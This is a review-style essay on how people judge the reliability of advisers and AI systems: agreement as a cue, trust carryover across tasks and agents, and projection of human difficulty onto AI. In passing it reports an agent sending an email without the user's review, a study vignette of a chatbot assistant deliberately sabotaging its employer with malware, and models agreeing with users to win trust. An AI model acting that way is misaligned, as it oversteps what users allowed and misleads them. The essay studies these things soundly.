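| Own accuracy | Agreement with a 60% accurate adviser | Agreement with an 80% accurate adviser |
|---|---|---|
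| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 77% |

Telling the two advisers apart is impossible for someone who is right half the time and becomes easy as their accuracy approaches 100%.

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were in that position, since they got about half the questions right. The researchers made every adviser, whatever its record, agree with the participant in two of the first four conversations and disagree in the other two. The lack of learning without feedback therefore shows that people could not judge an adviser by its arguments alone. It does not show what they would have done if good advisers had agreed with them more often than bad ones.

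Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how well agreement works as a guide to an adviser's reliability. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which had more, heard a recorded adviser's opinion and answered again. The researchers set the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time.

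In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. Advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and some sounded sure only when they were right. The more accurate advisers, and those whose confidence indicated when they were right, had more influence on participants without feedback, much as they did on participants with feedback.

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people give agreement more weight when they feel confident. This makes sense if people are more accurate when they feel confident. Someone who is right 70% of the time overall may be right 95% of the time when they feel sure, and the table shows how much more informative agreement is in those cases. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were right only 55% of the time even when they were at least 90% confident, so this method would barely have helped.

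### When agreement misleads

An adviser who shares a person's mistakes will agree with them often without being accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung created such an adviser in their second experiment, along with one who was more accurate but agreed less. For every ten judgements, of which the participant would typically get seven right and three wrong, the two advisers behaved as follows:

| Adviser | Agreed when participant was right | Agreed when participant was wrong | Accuracy | Agreement |
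|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often disagreed | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agreed | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |

The second adviser agreed more often when the participant was wrong (83%) than when the participant was right (79%), so its agreement was slight evidence that the participant was wrong. Yet participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accuracy did affect their behaviour, since accurate advisers changed participants' confidence more than inaccurate ones did, but agreement had a larger effect.

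Feedback made participants' trust depend much more on advisers' accuracy. But even participants who heard a tone after each wrong answer put more trust in advisers who agreed with them than in equally accurate ones who didn't. This resembles Boorman and colleagues' finding that people treat agreement as a sign of accuracy even when they also see outcomes.

A third experiment suggested that agreement increases trust more when people feel sure. The three advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed mostly when participants were confident, one mostly when they were unsure, and one regardless of their confidence. Without feedback, people trusted the first adviser more than the third. The comparison between the first and second was less clear, and only 23 people took part without feedback.

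The same thing happens with machines. In Lu and Yin's (2021) *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were chosen because most people felt sure about them. In those cases, the model's predictions matched the usual human answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on which of three versions participants saw. All three versions were right in 70% of the cases.

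In ten harder cases that followed, people relied more on the model that had always agreed than on the one that had agreed least. They relied on it more whether or not its predictions in these cases were right, and they rated it as more accurate and more competent.

Yet the least agreeable model gave the most useful advice in those first 20 cases. It agreed with the usual human answer in eight cases and was right in all eight. It disagreed in the other 12 and was right in six. A person could have taken its agreement as confirmation and its disagreement as a reason to reconsider. The model that always agreed could not have improved the usual answers, because it gave the same ones.

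Telling people how accurate the model had been overall made a large difference, even without telling them which predictions had been right. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. People then relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a clear overall effect.

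In a third experiment, also without feedback, people relied less on the model if it had disagreed with them when they felt sure, but only if they had also felt sure in the cases where it agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that people who feel sure treat the model's disagreement as an obvious mistake, but their experiments did not test this directly.

People also consider whether an adviser agrees with them when choosing whom to ask. In the nine experiments in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), people picked their advisers after some experience with them. Those who received feedback overwhelmingly picked an accurate adviser over an agreeable one, while preferences varied widely among those who didn't.

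Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers and Lu and Yin's models gave one-word or one-sentence answers, and none was a language model. A language model makes agreement harder to interpret because it can respond to the user's opinion. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of language models that could earn them undeserved trust. If the manager writes "I don't think we need a licence, do we?" and the model agrees, it may only be responding to the manager's opinion. The manager would learn more by asking without giving an opinion, though only on subjects where the manager's own judgement is better than chance.

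## Whether trust earned on one task carries over to another

Suppose a human assistant has written ten good market summaries, and the manager now needs the assistant's first legal memo. The summaries are a track record, but for a different task. This happens more often with a language model, because people use one chat window for summaries, spreadsheets and legal work.

### Knowing who knows what

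People learn early that someone can be an expert in one field and ignorant in another. Lutz and Keil (2002), in *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked children aged three to five whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about various things. Even three-year-olds chose sensibly when asked about typical work for one of the two jobs. Older children also carried trust over to other topics, but only those that seemed to belong to the same field. For example, they expected the doctor to know more about living things in general.

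Adults who live or work together learn in much finer detail who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this transactive memory. Each member of a couple or team remembers some things and, for the rest, remembers who knows them. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (1991), Wegner, Erber and Raymond gave pairs material to memorise. When pairs could divide the work their own way, dating couples recalled more than strangers. When the experimenters assigned each person topics to remember, the couples recalled less than the strangers, presumably because the imposed division clashed with the one they already used.

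A manager can judge which colleagues to trust with which tasks from their job titles, their degrees and years of watching them work. A language model has no job title, and its legal memo appears in the same window and style as its market summary, so the manager has to work out where one field ends and the next begins.

### Political agreement and sorting shapes

People can also badly misjudge each other's expertise. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested whether sharing someone's politics makes them seem better at a task unrelated to politics. Participants guessed whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a made-up category with no rule behind it, and said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw the answer of one of four sources, which were computer programs presented as earlier participants. Two sources agreed with the participant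 on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than guessing.

Participants saw each source classify 20 shapes, with feedback every time. They then rated each source's competence at the shape task from 0 to 100 and chose whose answers to see on new shapes. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

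| Source | Competence rating, experiment 1 | Competence rating, experiment 2 | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
| Opposed, 80% accurate | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Opposed, 50% accurate | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

In both experiments (97 and 101 participants), people rated a politically like-minded source that guessed at random as better at sorting shapes than an accurate source with opposing politics. Political agreement affected the ratings about twice as much as accuracy did. Participants also chose to hear from the like-minded guesser more often than from the accurate source with opposing politics, but this difference was statistically significant only in the first experiment.

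Agreement about the shapes can't explain this, because all four sources agreed with participants on about half of them. Marks and colleagues attribute it to the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression in one area to influence judgements in another. The statements were about cause and effect, such as whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics, so participants confident of their own answers could see agreement as a sign of good reasoning in general. That might justify trusting like-minded sources slightly more at first, but 20 shape answers with feedback should have removed most of the difference.

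The effect may be smaller in the general population, because the researchers kept only people who could reliably say which sources were more like them. This excluded 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. People who hadn't noticed the sources' politics are unlikely to have been influenced by it.

### One AI, three tasks

Biswas and colleagues tested whether trust carries over by having 240 US adults use one simulated AI assistant to judge whether sentences were grammatical, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each task had ten items, and participants did the tasks in different orders.

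Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right. They either answered each item themselves or let the AI answer it. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated again how likely the AI was to be right.

The accuracy levels are stylised and are not evidence of how current models perform. On grammar, the AI did worse than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time because each sentence was either correct or incorrect.

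The researchers' main finding is that people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. But their appendix contains other estimates, which make the effect of experience look smaller:

| Comparison | Difference in next starting belief, per 10 points |
|---|---|
| Final belief on the previous task, everyone pooled | 4.3 |
| The same, partly allowing for people's different baselines | 3.0 |
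| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 |

The two largest figures mix carryover with general optimism about machines. Someone who expects a lot from any AI will tend to finish one task and start the next with a high belief, even if the first task taught them nothing. Such differences between people were large in this study. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

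Comparing people only with themselves removes the effect of this optimism, and the carryover nearly disappears. That estimate is probably too low, because it uses only two starting beliefs per person. Someone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to finish it with one too. If their starting belief on the next task then returned to normal, the high final belief would appear to have lowered it.

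The AI's actual accuracy gives the cleanest evidence, because task order was random. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right on pictures would start the next task expecting accuracy about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right on grammar. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy at the end of those first tasks probably differed by much less than 60 points. If they differed by 30, about 1.8 of every 10 points of that difference carried over. Experience with one task therefore seems to affect expectations of the next, but probably by less than 3 to 4 points in 10.

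### Learning and delegating within a task

Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. To calculate the right amount, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held their starting belief, so they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and would move to 73% after a right answer or 64% after a wrong one holds that belief about as firmly as if they had already seen ten results. Bayes' rule then gives the correct response to each later result.

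Participants therefore updated their beliefs more slowly than their own predictions implied. However, many gave hypothetical answers that didn't fit the formula, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 updates from 7,200 trials. Looser rules that kept more of the data gave nearly the same result. Careless hypothetical answers could also make people look slower than they were, because errors in the benchmark weaken its apparent relationship with real changes in belief.

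Carryover matters more when people learn slowly. A manager who overrates a model's legal memos because its summaries were good will then have to see more bad memos before correcting that opinion.

Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. If a participant had a 50% chance of delegating, 10 points more confidence in the AI raised it to about 55%, and 10 points more self-confidence lowered it to about 46%. These are small changes. Someone who only wanted correct answers would delegate whenever they thought the AI was more likely to be right than they were, and never otherwise. Participants could earn a bonus for performance, but many may still have preferred to do some of the work themselves, or may have reported their beliefs only roughly.

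### How much carryover is right

If agents that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, then success on the first is evidence about the second, and some carryover of trust is rational. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict in treating any carryover as irrational on the grounds that the tasks are unrelated.

The right amount depends on how ability varies across the agents one might be dealing with. Someone who had scores for many agents on both tasks could calculate it:

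expected accuracy on new task = average on new task + r × (spread on new task / spread on old task) × (this agent's estimated accuracy on old task − average on old task)

Here, *r* is the correlation between agents' scores on the two tasks, and the spread is the standard deviation of those scores. The agent's estimated accuracy on the old task should come from the updating formula, because a raw score from a few results is partly luck.

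Suppose assistants get 80% of market summaries right on average, with a spread of 10 points, and 60% of legal memos, with a spread of 15. The correlation is 0.4. The manager has concluded from a long record that this assistant gets 95% of summaries right. The manager should then expect

60% + 0.4 × (15/10) × (95% − 80%) = 69%

of the assistant's legal memos to be right. Ignoring the summaries would give 60%, which is 9 points too low. Assuming that the assistant is equally good at everything would give 95%, which is 26 points too high. The larger mistake comes from forgetting that legal memos are harder for assistants in general.

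The summaries also leave the manager almost as uncertain as before about the accuracy of this assistant's memos. With a correlation of 0.4, the spread of plausible accuracies shrinks only from 15 points to about 14. In the updating formula, a starting belief with that spread counts as much as about ten memos, so after ten real memos the manager should give the direct record and the starting belief equal weight.

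When the two spreads are equal, the right carryover equals the correlation. Carrying over 3 points in 10 would be correct if the correlation were 0.3 and too little if it were 0.8. Biswas and colleagues' experiment can't show which correlation is right, because it had only one AI and the researchers made up its accuracy levels.

Participants also had their own reasons to expect a high correlation. Someone might have suspected that the experiment assigned people either a good AI or a poor one, right 80% or 40% of the time on every task. After seeing three right answers in ten, that person should have been almost certain they had the poor one and lowered their expectations for the next task by nearly as much as for the first.

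Carryover misled participants in this experiment. Each of them met all three accuracy levels, so those who began with the 30% task went on to tasks with higher accuracy (75% on average), while those who began with the 90% task went on to tasks with lower accuracy (45% on average). They had not been told this, so their expectations were not necessarily unreasonable, even though they were wrong here.

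For real agents, the correlation between tasks has to be measured, and it may differ between people and models. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but training makes them better at some tasks than others, as the children understood about the doctor and the mechanic. With language models, a large gap in general quality probably carries over to most tasks, so a manager who finds that a model is hopeless at summaries has good reason to doubt its memos. Among the leading models, performance on one task may be a much weaker guide to performance on another. The Claude Fable update that Kelly and colleagues tested, for example, brought large gains on pictures but hardly any on reasoning and language.

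Software for tracking trust can make the same mistake. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot prototype that compares an estimate of the user's trust with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness and intervenes when the two diverge. The trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark score, whether the user wants help with hiring, finance or law. The researchers list this as one of the ways the prototype differs from their intended design. A general score is a reasonable starting point only to the extent that it predicts performance on the user's task.

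### Students and an agent that sent email

The experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* seems to show the opposite of carryover, since students' trust in one AI agent changed from task to task. The 20 participants, all computer science undergraduates, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5:

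| Task, in order | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Email stands out in every column. The agent sent the message without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this. One had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have let them review it first.

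The researchers argue that students withdrew trust because an email can't be undone and other people see it, not simply because the stakes were high. The researchers had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet students wanted the least control over it. But for that task, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, so some of the lost trust may have been an ordinary reaction to poorer work.

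Trust barely varied across the other four tasks, ranging from 3.80 to 3.95. Students could have given such similar ratings because they judged each task separately and thought the agent had done well on all four, or because they had formed one general impression of it. The study therefore gives strong evidence that students treated the email differently, but little evidence about whether they distinguished the agent's skill at planning from its skill at comparing job offers.

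Every student compared the internship offers straight after the email, and trust went back up to 3.95, the highest of the five. Whatever bothered them about the email did not last. This makes sense if they objected to the agent acting without permission, because comparing job offers gave it no chance to do that again. But no group did the tasks in another order, so it is unclear whether trust would have been even higher if the email had not come first.

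The results are compatible with those of Biswas and colleagues, who asked what people expected before a task began. The students gave their ratings after seeing how the agent had done, so any earlier expectations would have affected their ratings less. *Assistant or Actor?* also suggests that people may carry over their opinion of an agent's competence from one task to the next, while deciding for each task how much freedom to give it.

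### From one agent to others

Trust can also spread between agents. After a human assistant makes a serious mistake, a manager may think worse of that assistant but not of assistants in general. People seem more likely to let one machine's mistake lower their trust in other machines.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 people in total, on failures in government services. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.3 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. Two similar studies, one with a nationally representative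 sample and one with people who worked or had trained in technology, also found gaps of about half a point.

Everyone in these three studies read about a failure before giving a rating, so the gap could mean that people already expected more mistakes from a benefits algorithm than from a benefits officer, rather than that the story changed their minds more. A further study with 502 people partly addressed this by telling everyone that 35% to 40% of such calculations were wrong on average. The gap remained (5.4 against 4.8).

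Participants in that study also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such jobs in different states were to each other. Algorithms received higher similarity ratings than people (5.6 against 4.5 out of 7), and this perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap. People who scored well on a quiz about AI showed the same gap as people who scored badly. In another study, the gap disappeared when participants read that the agent that failed came from a group whose members had little in common. This supports perceived similarity as the explanation and counts against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms.

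Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a similar spread in moral judgements. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a human or a chatbot, who deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. Other participants read about an assistant who did nothing wrong. Everyone then rated how likely the assistant's whole group was to behave badly, on a scale from 1 to 7:

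| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (study 1) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human personal assistants (study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| All AIs (study 2) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans (study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first study, with 720 people, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant, and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant. In the second, with 684 people, it damaged the reputation of all AIs but did not clearly affect the reputation of all humans.

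Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but participants knew far less about AIs than about humans, and people with weaker starting beliefs should change their minds more. Participants had met thousands of humans and already thought fairly badly of them, so they learned little new from one more saboteur. The two studies also concern moral trust. A manager who hears that one model sabotaged its employer learns little about whether another model can read a licensing statute.

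In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) propose that a bad experience with one algorithm makes people reluctant to use others that do unrelated jobs, because it weakens their belief in what humans and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues cite the paper as showing that one system's poor performance makes people less willing to use unrelated ones.

### When one failure should count against others

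Whether this spread is a mistake depends on how much the agents have in common. Longoni and colleagues think people overgeneralise, because government agencies buy their systems from different contractors or build their own, so the systems are unlikely to be alike. That is plausible for benefits software, but they did not measure how often such systems fail in the same way.

The case for generalising is much stronger with language models. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, and then a fault in one will probably be in the other. Suppose 10% of human assistants, and 10% of language models, misread a certain exemption in the licensing law. The manager catches one assistant doing so. If the assistants learned their law separately, the chance that the next one makes the same mistake is still 10%. Now the manager catches an AI product making the mistake, and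 thinks there is a 50% chance that a second product uses the same model. The chance that the second product shares the fault is

(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 55%

The 10% in the second half of the sum is probably too low, because Kim and colleagues found that even different models share many errors.

So it can be reasonable to let one AI's failure count against another AI more than one person's failure counts against another person. By the same reasoning, if the first product reads the exemption correctly, the manager should become more confident in the second. Longoni et al. and Manoli et al. studied only failures and wrongdoing, so their results can't show whether people extend credit from one AI to another as readily as they extend blame.

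The word "AI" also covers systems with almost nothing in common. The Arkansas algorithm cut the woman's hours in 2016, years before chatbots could write legal memos, and its mistakes don't show how well a current language model reads a statute. A failure by a model that its developer has since replaced is better evidence, but it becomes less informative with each new version. Before trusting a second product less, the manager could find out which model it runs on and give it the question that the first one got wrong.

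## What an easy mistake or a hard success reveals about a person and about an AI

If a human assistant adds up three licence fees wrongly, the manager will probably start to doubt the rest of the memo. If the assistant misreads an exemption that specialist lawyers argue about, the manager will worry much less. The simple updating formula counts each mistake as one failure, but people also consider how hard the task was. Considering difficulty works well for judging other people, but it works for judging an AI only if the same tasks are hard for the AI.

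### How people judge each other

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned this everyday reasoning into a formal model. Each agent has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also needs a condition about how much each result reveals:

- As tasks get harder, the ratio of a strong agent's success rate to a weak agent's goes up, so a success on a hard task is better evidence of high ability.
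- As tasks get easier, the ratio of a strong agent's failure rate to a weak agent's goes down, so a failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability.

(The paper prints the inequality for failures in reverse, apparently by mistake, since its predictions depend on the version given here.) The standard statistical models for scoring school exams, known as item response theory, meet these conditions.

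Suppose a new assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong assistant gets 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak assistant gets 80% and 15%. If the assistant fails an easy task, the chance that they are strong falls to

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 9%

The same calculation for each possible result gives:

| Result | Chance the assistant is strong | Expected success on the next hard task |
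|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 38% |
| Passed an easy task | 55% | 40% |
| Failed an easy task | 9% | 19% |
| Passed a hard task | 80% | 51% |
| Failed a hard task | 32% | 29% |

Passing an easy task reveals almost nothing, because nearly everyone passes.

Suppose that a language model's mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard. A strong model gets 90% of tasks right and a weak one 60%, whether the tasks are easy or hard for people. Any success then raises the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 60%, and any failure lowers it from 50% to 20%. A manager who used the table for human assistants would overreact to an easy failure (9% instead of 20%) and to a hard success (80% instead of 60%), and would underreact to a hard failure (32% instead of 20%).

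### Human projection

Dreyfuss and Raux call this mistake human projection: assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. They allow for projection by degrees:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The parameter λ measures how far a person projects human difficulties onto an AI, from 0 (seeing the AI's difficulties as they are) to 1 (seeing only human ones). Projecting can be a sensible default for someone who has a good idea of what people find hard but only a vague idea of what is hard for an AI. Their best estimate may combine the two. Companies also design chatbots to talk like people, which makes projecting more tempting.

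People project their own preferences onto both AI and other people, but they usually predict other people more accurately. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what a generative AI would choose in a series of decision problems, and their predictions leaned towards what they would choose themselves. Another group predicted other people's choices and leaned towards their own about as much, but their average predictions were substantially more accurate.

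### Forecasting ChatGPT's maths results

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict an AI's results. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test in maths and science, and had about 40 adults attempt each one online. They measured a problem's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 tried each problem once.

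ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people, but it failed nearly a fifth of them no matter how hard people found them. How hard a problem was for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. OpenAI has since replaced this model, so its scores are used here only for comparison with what people expected of it.

The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Participants attempted ten problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the test-taker had answered each one correctly.

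| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for a person | 85% | 30% | 64% |
| Forecast for ChatGPT | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT's actual results | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |

People predicted ChatGPT's overall performance almost exactly, but they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. For each 10-point increase in human difficulty, their forecasts fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 7 for a person.

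The gentler slope for ChatGPT could mean that people projected only partly, or that they thought of it as an unusually good mathematician who struggles less with hard problems. To separate these explanations, the researchers looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about human test-takers. Their forecasts for humans fell by 3.5 points for each 10 points of difficulty, nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This suggests that people pictured ChatGPT as a gifted human. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who gave high forecasts for nearly everything would be in the optimistic group and also have a flat slope.

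Next, about 800 people forecast how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, saw whether it had got a different problem right, and revised their forecast. The estimated slopes imply that success on a hard problem raised forecasts about 13 points more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. For human test-takers, the differences were about 16 and 11 points.

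Participants could not have known that a problem's difficulty for humans was irrelevant to ChatGPT's results. Their theory that it mattered was reasonable, though wrong for this model on these problems. It would be more worrying if they kept the theory after seeing contrary results.

### Strange errors and ordinary ones

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied how people react to errors that no human would make. Their field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matched each question to an answer from a library that the site's staff had checked, so when it failed, it typically gave a good answer to a different question. A parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, which is useless but looks like a human misunderstanding. The parent might instead get a discussion of baby food brands,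 which is also useless and doesn't look like a mistake a human would make.

Parents rated real exchanges for usefulness and for how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers then chose five pairs of equally useless answers that differed in how human the mistake was. They showed 905 current or expectant parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw understandable mistakes and the rest saw strange ones.

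Strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable ones did, and their trust 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. These were about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence about real use is much weaker than the evidence about trust.

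A person who answers a question about car seats with advice on baby food is probably not listening, so the rest of their advice would be suspect too. Dewey's mismatches could be just as odd, but its other answers came from the same checked library, and Dreyfuss and Raux report that users found them very useful on average. Strange errors are also easy to notice, an advantage that trust ratings don't capture. A parent sees at once that an answer about baby food is useless, and a manager would notice a memo about the wrong industry. A memo that applies a plausible but wrong exemption could do far more damage because it is harder to catch.

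People do not always punish mistakes on easy tasks more than mistakes on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people work with an AI that generated diagrams. They planted errors at a rate of 10%, 30% or 50%, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This surprised the researchers.

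This can be reconciled with the maths experiment, where difficulty also mattered least for ChatGPT's failures. A 5-point difference in belief might hardly change what people do. Between 2023 and 2026, people may also have become used to AI failing at simple things. Neither experiment separates these explanations.

### Giving an AI everything or nothing

Projection can persist even after people have seen many results. Dreyfuss and Raux analysed a manager who has easy and hard tasks to hand out, knows how well people do on both, and learns about an AI only from the tasks it receives. The manager judges the AI by a single level of ability and fully projects human difficulty onto it. They asked which arrangements could last, in the sense that the manager's best explanation of the results would give no reason to change the arrangement. (Economists call this a Berk-Nash equilibrium.)

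A manager who doesn't use the AI at all can continue that way indefinitely, because they see no results that could correct a low opinion of it. But a manager who uses it for only one kind of task won't keep doing so, even when that would be best. If the AI beats people on the hard tasks, the manager concludes that it has more ability than people and must therefore beat them on the easy tasks too. If it does worse than people, the manager concludes that it has less ability and stops using it altogether.

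In their next experiment, for example, people got 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Under the logistic curve often used to score exams, an AI that gets 66% of those hard problems right should get 96% of the easy ones. A manager who believed this would give the AI the easy problems as well as the hard ones. The AI would then get only 66% of the easy ones right. If the manager still assumed that the AI had a single ability level, the estimate that best fit both results would be 90% on easy problems and 42% on hard ones. Both figures are wrong, but both are above the human rates, so the manager would keep giving the AI all the work.

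Real people are less stubborn than this imaginary manager. Participants in the experiment chose 60 times, 30 for each kind of problem, whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI. After each choice, they saw whether it had succeeded. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI had a name, Morgan, and a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 read a neutral description of a "black box" that made no reference to human beings.

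| Final decision | Expected successes out of 20 | Human-like AI | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for hard problems only | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| AI for nothing, or for easy problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

Most people in both groups found the best arrangement, which they could not have done under full projection. But presenting the AI as human-like more than doubled the share of people who used it for everything. People who used the human-like version, called Morgan, also tended to link its performance on easy problems to its performance on hard ones, while final beliefs about the black box's performance on the two were unrelated.

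The neutral presentation lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which alone could have made them less likely to use it for everything. The gap of about 20 points remained after the researchers accounted for those expectations. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the neutral presentation also made people less likely to use the AI for everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best arrangement. The researchers suspected that many had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The evidence that the neutral presentation improves decisions comes only from that sample of 117 people, who saw the labels.

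Using the AI for everything was also a small mistake here. It led to 1.2 fewer successes out of 20, compared with 4.3 fewer for never using it. A manager who gives a model all the work because it writes brilliant market summaries loses little if its spreadsheets are nearly as good as a human assistant's, but a lot if they are much worse.

Other evidence also suggests that people judge an AI's abilities on a single scale. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

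### Why a stronger model can mislead people more

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, compare two hypothetical models. The first can do arithmetic and nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model would score higher on any ordinary test. But a user who learns the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and all its answers will be right. A user who sees the second model succeed at arithmetic may conclude that it can do all maths and give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

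The second user still gets twice as many right answers. If a right answer is worth one unit and a wrong one costs *c*, the second user comes out behind only when

2/3 − c/3 < 1/3

which means that *c* must be greater than 1. The stronger model is worse for this user only if a wrong answer costs more than a right answer is worth, as it might with legal memos.

To learn how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each time, a person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. They revised their estimates more often when the questions seemed related, and more often after a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers'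 examples also fit the ability model. A right answer to a basic question about colours would barely affect expectations about chemistry, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs and compared the predictions with the actual answers of eight models. A model scored higher when people were predicted to be confident in its right answers and doubtful of its wrong ones. The weight given to doubt depended on how sure a user would need to be before relying on the model. If the user would rely on it whenever success seemed more likely than not, confidence and doubt counted equally, and GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569). If the user would need to be at least 99% sure, doubt about wrong answers counted 99 times as much. GPT-4 then had the worst score (0.379), and Alpaca, a much smaller model,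 had the best (0.392).

Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People would have been roughly 62% confident in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61% confident in Alpaca's. This tiny difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so some of it may be chance.

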